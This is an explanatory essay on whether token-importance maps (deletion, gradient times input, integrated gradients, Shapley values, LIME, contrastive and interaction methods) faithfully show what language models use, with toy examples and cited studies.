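# Whether highlighted words show what a language model actually uses

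## How words are given importance scores

A language model is a program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Current models contain billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a model gave one answer and not another. People often try to explain an answer with an attribution method, which computes an importance score for each word or piece of a word, meant to express how much it matters to the model's output. Software then shades the text by these scores to produce a token map.

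Developers use token maps to find errors and look for biases. A map's plausibility is how convincing it is to a human reader, and its faithfulness is how accurately it shows what the model depends on. A map can be plausible without being faithful. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the tension between plausibility and faithfulness well known and consider it worse in language models than in simpler models.

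Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trained a small neural network to sort questions by the kind of answer each calls for, such as a number, a date, or a yes or no. Their paper, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, includes maps that show tokens in red if they count towards the network's prediction, blue if they count against it, and grey if they are neutral. For questions like "how many townships have a population above 50", which the network classed as asking for a number, the maps highlighted "how many". A reader would naturally conclude that the network chose "number" because of those two words, and that without them it would have chosen another class or been less sure. For the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", theiMap highlighted "charles" as a trigger for the yes-or-no class. A first name is not good evidence that a question calls for a yes or no,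 and Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an undesirable correlation.

Whether either conclusion holds depends on the arithmetic behind the colours.

### What the scores are computed from

Language models read text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and uses the embeddings to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so people often use the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. This choice affects the importance scores. Suppose deleting one word halves a probability from 0.8 to 0.4, and deleting another halves a different probability from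 0.02 to 0.01. Both deletions lower the log-probability by 0.69, but the first lowers the plain probability by forty times as much as the second.

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the number that the map is meant to explain. It may be the log-probability of one next token, or a classifier's score for one class. A long answer has one such number, and therefore a separate map, for each token. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a translation system and traced the German output "und" mostly to the English "and", and "morgen" mostly to "morning".

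The gradient of $f$ lists, for each number in the input, how fast $f$ changes when that number changes slightly. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, an attention weight is how much one position in the text draws on another, as a share of the total, when the model updates its internal state. Researchers dispute whether attention weights can serve as importance scores, and the five methods below don't use them. All five score input words by their effect on an output, though people also score words in training documents by their effect on what a model learns.

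### Deleting one word at a time

The most direct method is leave-one-out deletion. Run the model on the full text and record $f(x)$. Remove token $i$, run the model again, and subtract:

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. A positive score means that removing the token lowered the output. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works even when the model's parameters are secret. It takes one run for the full text and one for each token, or 201 runs for a text of 200 tokens.

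One can remove a token by cutting it out, replacing it with a special blank token, or setting its embedding to zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set the embedding to zero in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Whatever replaces the token is part of the baseline input, the neutral input with which the method compares the real one. The size of the removed piece also affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the resulting map centred on the main subject only when the squares were large. With text, the choice is between removing tokens, words or whole sentences.

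### Using gradients

Gradient times input replaces all those runs with one calculation:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One forward pass through the network computes the output, and one backward pass computes the slope of the output with respect to every input number. To score a token, the method multiplies each number in its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token in the model) by that number's slope and adds the results. This takes very little computation, but it requires access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell a model through an online interface usually do not give.

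Ancona and colleagues use a forecast of capital from two investments, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, to explain why the slope is multiplied by the input. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, are the amounts that one more unit in each investment would add. If somebody has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the total and the second only 100. The slope describes the effect of a small change around the present input, whereas the product estimates what the input has contributed compared with zero.

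A slope-based score is only an estimate, because the slope at one point can be a poor guide to how the output changes further away. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with one input, whose output equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input makes a difference. But the curve is flat at 2, so the slope and the score there are both zero.

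Their remedy is integrated gradients. Instead of taking the slope only at the real input $x$, the method takes it all along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to $x$, and averages:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

To approximate this path integral, one chooses a baseline, places evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients at those points, and multiplies by the distance, $x_i - x_i'$. In the tiny network, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output.

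That match is no accident. Integrated gradients have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

At each step along the line, $f$ changes by the sum of each input's slope times its movement. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives both the total change in $f$ and the sum of the scores, so the two are equal. This property, completeness, guarantees that the scores have the right total, but it does not determine how that total should be split between the tokens, because other paths between the same two endpoints also give scores with the right total.

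Each point on the line requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for the translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up and using more points if they do not. They use all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a reasonable way to represent unimportance, though they concede that it corresponds to no actual text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution for language models, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

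### Shapley values and LIME

Deletion tests each word against one background only, namely all the other words. Shapley values test it against every possible background. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Lundberg and Lee made them popular for explaining models with SHAP, a set of estimation methods that they introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). For a text with a set $N$ of $n$ tokens:

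$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$S$ is a subset of the tokens that leaves out token $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present and the baseline fills the other places. If every token starts out blanked and the tokens are put back one by one in some order, the output changes by some amount when token $i$ returns. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders, and the fraction supplies the weights for this average. Leave-one-out deletion is the single term of the sum in which all the other tokens are already back.

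Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts these methods into one notation, set out the result behind the appeal of Shapley values. Exactly one way of dividing the credit satisfies four conditions:

- The scores add up to the total change in output.
- Two interchangeable tokens get equal scores.
- A token that never changes anything gets zero.
- When one combines two models by adding their outputs with fixed weights, the scores combine in the same way.

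Sarpong and Commey point out that Shapley values are unique only once someone has decided what $v(S)$ is, that is, what it means for a word to be absent. Replacing absent words with a fixed baseline can give different Shapley values than replacing them with words likely in the context, even for the same model and text.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ tokens. Twenty tokens require more than a million runs, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. People therefore estimate the values, either by sampling random orders of the tokens, which takes about one run per token for each order, or by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of subsets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes these methods and shortcuts for particular kinds of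 model.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, takes a different route. It replaces the model, in the neighbourhood of one text, with a much simpler model that a person can read. The procedure blanks out random selections of tokens, runs the real model on each damaged text, and fits a linear formula $g$ that predicts the model's output from a list $z$ of which tokens are present:

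$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes texts close to the original count for more, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ favours simple formulas, usually ones with few non-zero terms. The coefficients of the fitted formula are the importance scores. Like deletion, LIME needs only the model's outputs. The amount of computation depends on the number of damaged texts, which the user picks. Because the selections are random, a second run can give somewhat different scores. The scores also don't have to add up to the model's actual output, a weakness that Palikhe and colleagues mention. With a specific choice of weights, no penalty and all subsets included, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values, and SHAP's regression estimate is based on this result.

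The table sets the demands of the five methods side by side for a text of $n$ tokens.

| Method | Access to the model | Cost | What the user has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | outputs only | n + 1 runs | what replaces a deleted token |
| Gradient times input | parameters and gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | nothing further (the comparison is with zero) |
| Integrated gradients | parameters and gradients | about 20 to 300 forward and backward passes, sometimes more | baseline input, number of points |
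| Shapley values | outputs only | 2 to the power n runs if exact, about n runs per sampled order | meaning of absence, number of samples |
| LIME | outputs only | one run per damaged text | blanking rule, weights, penalty, number of samples |

### A case in which the methods agree

A simple model might score film reviews by adding fixed weights for the words they contain: −2 for "dull", −1 for "slow" and 0 for "film". The input for each word is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The review "dull slow film" gets −3, and the baseline with all three words absent gets 0.

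Deleting "dull" moves the score from −3 to −1, so its leave-one-out score is −3 − (−1) = −2. For gradient times input, the slope for "dull" is −2 everywhere and the input is 1, which also gives −2. For integrated gradients, the average slope is therefore −2, and multiplying it by a distance of 1 gives −2. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the change from adding "dull" to neither of the other words, "slow" alone, "film" alone, or both, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The change is −2 each time and the weights sum to 1, so the Shapley value is also −2. The same reasoning gives −1 for "slow" and 0 for "film", so all four methods produce the same map.

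LIME gives the same scores as the other methods if one turns off the penalty and samples enough damaged texts, because its simple formula can then match the model exactly. With the penalty on, LIME may shrink the coefficients or drop "slow" altogether.

This agreement is expected, because the weights of a linear model fully describe each word's effect. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, treats the parameters of such a model as its attributions. But the agreement depends on the all-absent baseline. If the baseline text also contains "dull", the word does not differ between the two inputs, so integrated gradients, Shapley values and replacement by the baseline all give it 0. Gradient times input still gives −2, because it always compares with zero.

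If the first four methods start from the same all-absent baseline and their maps still differ, the model cannot be linear. Multiplying two inputs, as Sarpong and Commey's model does, is enough to make the maps differ. Such a model is like a score that rises by 1 only if "must" and "see" both occur. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each word one half. Deletion gives each word 1, because removing either one destroys the whole effect, and so does gradient times input. For each of these last two methods, the scores add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. If the baseline already contains "must", integrated gradients give all the credit to "see".

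Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output changes only after both inputs have been raised from zero, whichever is raised first. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

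Language models constantly multiply and compare quantities, so attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order of importance and 0 means no relation.

### Token maps for current language models

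All five methods are older than today's chatbots, but people still use them or close variants. Inseq, a Python library that Bau Lab teaches in a course, applies integrated gradients, gradient times input, deletion, LIME and several others to text-generating models such as Llama, and gives a separate set of scores for each token the model writes. The course page recommends particular caution with LIME and SHAP. According to 2024 research it cites, transformers cannot represent a purely additive model, the kind that both methods fit to them.

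Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read the replies cannot use gradients. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) designed a method for this situation in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. They also had to deal with randomness, since such a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so comparing a single answer from before and after a change to the prompt proves little.

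The method collects many answers to the original prompt, 40 by default in the published code. It then swaps one word for a synonym, supplied by GPT-4 in the experiments, and collects a second set of answers. A separate model converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The word's score is the energy distance between the two sets, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets minus the average distance within each set. The method averages this score over several synonyms. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, it shuffles the answers between the sets hundreds of times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. With 40 answers per prompt and three synonyms per word, scoring a prompt of 60 different words takes 7,200 answers on top of the original 40.

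Replacing a word with a synonym also measures something different from deleting it. A word can score close to zero when replaced because its synonyms affect the answer in the same way, even if deleting it would change the answer completely.

Rauba and colleagues present the method as a tool for audits. In their map of a request for legal advice, the darkest words describe the alleged crime. In another map, the person's name stands out, which they take as a sign of unwanted reliance and a reason to investigate. They also ranked the words of a prompt by importance for seven models and compared the rankings. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attribute the differences to the models, but some of the variation could be sampling noise. In another of their experiments, the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated until the number of samples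 was large.

In Rauba and colleagues' clinical example, the map highlights the five words of a patient description with the largest effect on the model's recommendation, but none of the five effects was statistically distinguishable from chance. They read this as evidence that the model is stable, and perhaps it is. But the map would highlight five words even if no swap made a detectable difference, so highlighting alone doesn't show that a word affected the recommendation.

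## What it means for a model to use a word

A model uses a word if changing that word would change the model's output. Researchers can test this by changing the word, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call this subtractive counterfactual reasoning. They equate it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in all but one respect. They count 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, that simulate removing parts of the input.

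A word can also leave traces inside a model without affecting the output. Researchers look for such traces with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property of the text, such as its topic, from the model's internal state. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model's predictions do not depend on the property. Researchers need an intervention to find out whether they do.

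### What the claim leaves open

Suppose a classifier is given "The room was dirty and the staff were rude" and assigns the label "negative" a probability of 0.98. Without "rude", the probability is 0.90. The word affected the probability but not the label, so whether the model used it depends on which output we mean. A chatbot has more outputs to choose from, such as the next token, a whole sentence, or whether it answers the request.

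The effect of changing a word also depends on what replaces it. A synonym such as "impolite" may change nothing, while "polite" may turn a bad review into a mixed one. Deleting the word can produce a text unlike anything in the model's training data.

A claim that a model uses a word also has to specify which other words remain in the text. "Rude" may add little while "dirty" is present, but the label may depend entirely on "rude" once "dirty" is deleted.

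Finally, some methods keep the model fixed and others retrain it, and Covert and colleagues list both kinds. Suppose "dirty" and "rude" always occur together in the training reviews, and the model happens to give all its weight to "dirty". Deleting "dirty" from a review changes this model's output. But a new model, trained on the same reviews with "dirty" removed, would put the weight on "rude" and classify the reviews just as well. The existing model depends on "dirty", although the task can be learned without it. A token map is normally a claim about the existing model, so a retraining experiment alone can't confirm or refute it.

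### Two models with the same map

The choice of what happens to the other words causes trouble even in models with two tokens. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a token is present and 0 if it is absent. An OR model outputs 1 if at least one token is present, and an AND model outputs 1 only if both are:

$$f_{\text{OR}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 \qquad\qquad f_{\text{AND}} = x_1x_2$$

Both models output 1 for a text with both tokens and 0 for the empty baseline. The OR model still outputs 1 when either token is deleted from the full text, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. Its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is also 0 when the other token is present. The AND model is the "must see" example again, so deletion and gradients both give each token a score of 1.

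Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each token 1/2 in both the OR and AND models. For integrated gradients, both inputs equal $\alpha$ at each point on the straight line from the baseline to the full text. The slope for each input is $1 - \alpha$ in the OR model and $\alpha$ in the AND model, and both slopes average 1/2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Shapley values average over the orders in which the tokens can be restored. The first token restored produces the whole output in the OR model, and the last one does in the AND model. Each token comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so its average is 1/2 in both models.

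A third model, which simply adds one half for each token present, has the same integrated gradients and Shapley values again.

| Model | Deleting one token | Leave-one-out | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | output stays at 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| AND | output falls to 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| One half per token | output falls to 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

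So two words could be shaded equally whether the model's output stays the same when either one is removed or requires both. Let the output be $a$ with only the first token present, $b$ with only the second, $c$ with both, and 0 for the baseline. The Shapley values are then $(c + a - b)/2$ and $(c + b - a)/2$. Their sum is $c$ and their difference is $a - b$, but they don't determine $a + b$, which is 2 for OR, 0 for AND and 1 for the third model.

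Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions. The scores have to predict the effects of those interventions, and the altered inputs have to be of a kind that appeared in training. By the first condition, whether the shared map is accurate depends on the intervention. It is accurate for deleting both tokens, since it predicts a drop of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and all three models' outputs drop by 1. For deleting one token, it predicts a drop of 1/2, which is correct only for the third model, since the OR model's output doesn't drop and the AND model's drops by 1.

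### When either word would do

Real text contains many words that can stand in for each other. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) examined DistilBERT, a small transformer that they had trained further to classify film reviews. They found that each negative adjective mattered less to the classification when more of them described the same noun. In the extreme case, any one of the adjectives is enough, so deleting them one at a time would suggest that the model used none of them, even though deleting them all would change the result.

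People who study causation know this problem well. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but it would be odd to say that the votes did not cause the victory. Under the definition they build on, an event is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other circumstances. If $N$ is the smallest number of changes needed, the event's degree of responsibility is $1/(N+1)$. Five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the election, so each of the eleven votes has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, each winning vote is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

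For the toy models, this measure gives each token a score of 1/2 in OR, because the other token has to be removed first, and 1 in AND. It therefore distinguishes the two models, which Shapley values do not, and unlike leave-one-out, it does not imply that the OR model used neither token. The definition of use must also allow for changes to other tokens. A model uses a token if changing it would change the output, either in the text as it stands or after some stated change to the other tokens. The definition requires stating that change because almost any word affects the output in some context.

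Two papers give nearly opposite answers to how a map should divide credit between copies. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with teams of AI agents instead of words, but the problem is the same. If every agent has a clone, leave-one-out fails, because the clone still does whatever the removed agent did. The paper holds that a reasonable method should give clones equal credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds redundant material to the input of open models such as GPT-2, OPT and Mistral, and rates a method more highly if it keeps credit on one representative copy than if it spreads the credit over all of them.

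Equal credit seems right if the question is which copy mattered, since nothing distinguishes the copies. But if ten sentences state the same fact and any one of them would be enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/10, and a minor detail that occurs once can outrank each of them. To find out which fact mattered, it would be better to score the ten sentences as one unit.

No amount of deletion can show whether a model uses a word or would use it only as a backup. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. An analysis that includes only the throws and the bottle is the OR model, which treats the two throws alike. It identifies Suzy's throw as the cause only if it also includes whether each rock hit. Similarly, a network might compute its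 answer from one mention of a fact and draw on another mention only when the first is missing. Every combination of deletions could then give the same outputs as in a network that always draws on both. Telling these networks apart requires intervening on their internal states.

### Why this word and not another

Researchers usually take too little care in choosing which output to explain. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary gradient-times-input map tends to highlight the last word before the prediction, here "from", because it rules out verbs that do not end in "-ing". The prediction does depend on "from", but that does not explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying".

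Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore score words by their effect on the difference between two possible outputs, the target $t$ and an alternative $u$, which they call the foil. For deletion, the score is:

$$\text{score}_i = \bigl[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\setminus i})\bigr] - \bigl[q(u \mid x) - q(u \mid x_{\setminus i})\bigr]$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a given next token. If $q$ is a log-probability and deleting a word halves the probability of both "barking" and "crying", each bracket is 0.69 and the score is 0. The word affects both options equally, so it does not help explain the choice between them. The same subtraction works for gradients.

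The map changes with the foil. "Dog" stands out when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" stands out when "barking" is compared with "walking". These maps don't contradict each other, because they describe different outputs. Readers therefore need to know the foil to interpret a contrastive map.

Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. After "Many teenagers were helping", for instance, "themselves" is right and "herself" is wrong, and the deciding word is "teenagers". They tried 12 types of pair on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Contrastive maps generally pointed to the deciding word more reliably than ordinary maps, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the deciding word was further away. This is good evidence that contrast filters out irrelevant dependence on nearby words, but weaker evidence about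 what the models used, because a model can predict the right pronoun without following the grammatical rule.

They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-times-input map and 65.6% with a contrastive one, so the practical gain was small.

Contrast is especially useful for words that should prevent an answer. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked Qwen3 models for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. Using a modified form of gradient times input, Tan and colleagues scored how much each word in the prompt favored the comma over "and". The word "commas" should count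 clearly against the comma in a model that follows the instruction. It did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the smallest one.

So a map can be informative because an obviously relevant word lacks the expected colour. Across four benchmarks, Tan and colleagues found that too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern among the failures they could explain. For this use, a map must show the direction of each word's effect, because a map that shows only the size would give the same colour to a word that encourages commas and one that discourages them.

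Tan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of foil matters. For each of 12 failures, they tried three other plausible foils, and on average 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the error stayed the same. The maps are probably more stable than in the dog example because these foils were all alternatives to the same mistake, whereas "crying" and "walking" differ from "barking" in different ways. A good foil can also be hard to find. Tan and colleagues required one that would put the model back on a correct course, and this requirement and their other checks left only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark.

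Formatting tokens are awkward for any definition based on intervention. Many models place a special marker at the start of every text, and removing it can disrupt the output even though it contains no evidence about the question. These markers often receive very large scores. Subtracting a foil cancels only what affects both options equally, and Tan and colleagues still had to leave the markers out when they scaled the colours of their contrastive maps. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes a similar rule for Llama models: because formatting tokens carry no meaning from the question, they get no score and stay fixed while the other tokens change.

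By the definition above, the model does use the start marker. But the marker is the same in every prompt, so it cannot explain why two prompts get different answers. This is a good reason to leave it off a map of the evidence, as long as the reader knows it was left out. In one mathematics problem, Tan and colleagues traced the wrong answer overwhelmingly to built-in biases, above all to the start marker, and hardly at all to the reasoning in the prompt. A map that omitted the marker and scaled its colours to the strongest remaining word would make that reasoning look far more influential than it was.

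### Whether one score per word is enough

One might object that no single number per token can describe how tokens work together. With $n$ tokens, a model can have a different output for each of $2^n$ combinations, but a map has only $n$ scores. Changing the scoring rule does not solve this. Degrees of responsibility distinguish OR from AND, but a model that needs any two of three tokens and a model that needs either the first or both of the others have the same degrees, 1/2 for every token.

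Negation shows how misleading the result can be. Janizek and colleagues gave "this movie was not bad" to two models. DistilBERT classed it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler network classed it as negative with 97.6%. A toy version of the correct behaviour gives "bad" a score of −1, "not bad" a score of +1, and "not" alone a score of 0:

$$f = -x_{\text{bad}} + 2\,x_{\text{not}}\,x_{\text{bad}}$$

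Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the score by 2, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 1. But the Shapley value of "bad" is 0, because it averages the word's effect over both orders in which the two words can be added back. Adding "bad" before "not" lowers the score by 1, and adding it after "not" raises the score by 1. "Not" therefore gets all the credit, although it has no effect on the score without "bad". Integrated gradients give the same values for both words.

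The usual reply is to measure the tokens together. For two tokens, the interaction is:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction between two tokens equals the sum of their leave-one-out scores minus the effect of deleting both. It is −1 for OR, where either token is enough, +1 for AND, where both are required, and +2 for "not bad". One additional run, with both tokens deleted, is therefore enough to distinguish models with identical Shapley maps.

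In longer texts, the interaction between two words can depend on the rest of the text, so one has to average over backgrounds, and there are competing ways to do this. According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, follows the rule that the interaction of two features is the Shapley value of one when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes as a drawback that this index's scores no longer add up to the total effect once pairs are included. In the OR model, the two single scores and the pair score sum to 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, though the output rose by 1. The Shapley-Taylor index preserves the total but doesn't follow the older index's rule.

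Janizek and colleagues instead use integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients to the scores that integrated gradients produce, to measure how much token $j$ affects the importance of token $i$. For OR, each token gets 3/4 for its own effect and each of the two cross terms is −1/4. For AND, all four numbers are 1/4. Both sets add up to 1, as they should, but the different values distinguish OR from AND. In the film review, the method showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions, such as "movie bad", in the simpler network.

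Measuring these interactions takes a lot of computation. After the leave-one-out runs, a text of 200 tokens needs another run for each of its 19,900 pairs, and it has more than 1.3 million groups of three. The pair runs measure each pair against only one background. Calculating the Shapley interaction index exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as the input grows. Janizek and colleagues tried to estimate it for 1,000 inputs of 500 features each, using a small five-layer network and only 200 samples, and projected that the calculation would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians scaled better, but they require second derivatives, which are zero in networks built from straight-line pieces, so such networks need a smooth approximation first.

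Even with unlimited computing power, one could not fit 19,900 pair scores on a page as coloured words. Deleting groups of words takes much less computation if one already suspects which words belong together. For example, to test whether a review's negative adjectives duplicate each other, one can delete them all at once and compare the effect with the effects of deleting each separately. This reveals nothing about combinations that nobody thought to test.

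## Why a map that looks right may be wrong

Testing a map by changing words takes many runs of the model. Judging whether the coloured words make sense is much quicker, but it only measures the map's plausibility. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge will believe that the prediction rests on reasons that played no part in it.

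Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People want an explanation because they don't know how the model works, so they can't tell by reading the explanation whether it is accurate. For the same reason, they can't supply correct maps to compare it with. They can mark the words that justify the right answer, but a map also has to explain wrong answers, and those words may have had nothing to do with the mistake. The exception is a test in which researchers plant a cue and so know what the model uses.

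A map that helps its users may also be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to what the model used. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

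Jacovi and Goldberg also object to calling a method simply faithful or unfaithful. A map reduces a long calculation to a few numbers, so it loses information, and a long enough search will find inputs for which any method is wrong. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A method might be good enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness, and the result will depend on the intervention, as it did for the map that the OR and AND models share.

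### From sensible words to a faithful map

People who trust a map because it looks right seldom spell out their reasoning. It seems to go like this:

1. These words are the right evidence for the answer.
2. The model is accurate.
3. So the model relies on these words.
4. The map highlights these words.
5. So the map is faithful.

A model can be accurate without relying on the right evidence. It may have learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the evidence a person would use. Suppose a training set contains hotel reviews from two websites, and every review ends with the name of its site. On the first site 95% of the reviews are negative, and on the second 95% are positive. A model that uses only the site name is right 95% of the time. Another model that uses words such as "dirty" and "rude" might be equally accurate. Both models label a complaint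 about a dirty room on the first site as negative, but a map that highlights "dirty" is correct only for the model that uses that word.

Test reviews from a third site, unlike more reviews from the same two, would show whether the model depends on the site name, because the name no longer predicts the label there. If the model remains accurate, it probably doesn't depend on the site name, though it may have learned another shortcut that works on all three sites.

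Even if the model does rely on "dirty" and "rude", a method can highlight those words without examining the model's computation. A program could colour every word on a list of negative adjectives. It would produce the same map for the model that reads complaints, where the map would be right, and for the model that reads site names, where it would be wrong. A sensible-looking map is evidence of faithfulness only if the method would probably have produced a different map for a model that used something else.

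Readers can also wrongly reject a faithful map because it looks odd. A faithful map of the model that relies on site names would highlight the site name and leave "dirty" and "rude" uncoloured. Someone who assumes the model works sensibly would think the map was broken.

| | Map highlights "dirty" and "rude" | Map highlights the site name |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on "dirty" and "rude" | looks right, is right | looks wrong, is wrong |
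| Model relies on the site name | looks right, is wrong | looks wrong, is right |

Sundararajan and colleagues found "charles" highlighted as a trigger for the yes-or-no class, and they blamed the network rather than the map. A developer who chose attribution methods by how plausible their maps look would tend to discard the ones that reveal such faults. But an odd map may also be wrong, since random scores look odd too.

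### Agreement with human highlights

Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing importance scores with the words people highlight. In *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020) had people read short crime reports from local US news sites. The readers rated how likely the main suspect was to be guilty and how strongly the author seemed to believe it, and highlighted the words behind each rating. Most of the 1,821 reports received at least five responses. The researchers then trained models based on BERT, an early transformer, to predict the average ratings, and applied integrated gradients to versions trained without the highlights.

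Words that people highlighted more often than chance received higher importance scores (p < 0.01). If the two groups of words really had the same average score, a difference at least this large would turn up less than 1% of the time. That doesn't mean the difference was large. The correlation between the size of a word's score, ignoring its sign, and how often people highlighted the word was only 0.07. A linear relation with highlighting therefore accounts for about half a percent (0.07 squared) of the variation in the size of the scores. Kreiss and colleagues say that the overall correspondence is "not high".

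The weak correlation shows that the scores were somewhat related to human judgement. It doesn't show that the models relied on the words people highlighted, because the scores might favour those words for some other reason. The scores weren't necessarily wrong, either. The models may have processed the reports differently from people, or integrated gradients may have misrepresented what the models did. Kreiss and colleagues mention both possibilities and lean towards the first, because also training the models on the highlights improved their predictions. This suggests the highlights contained information the models had not been using, but it is only indirect evidence about the scores.

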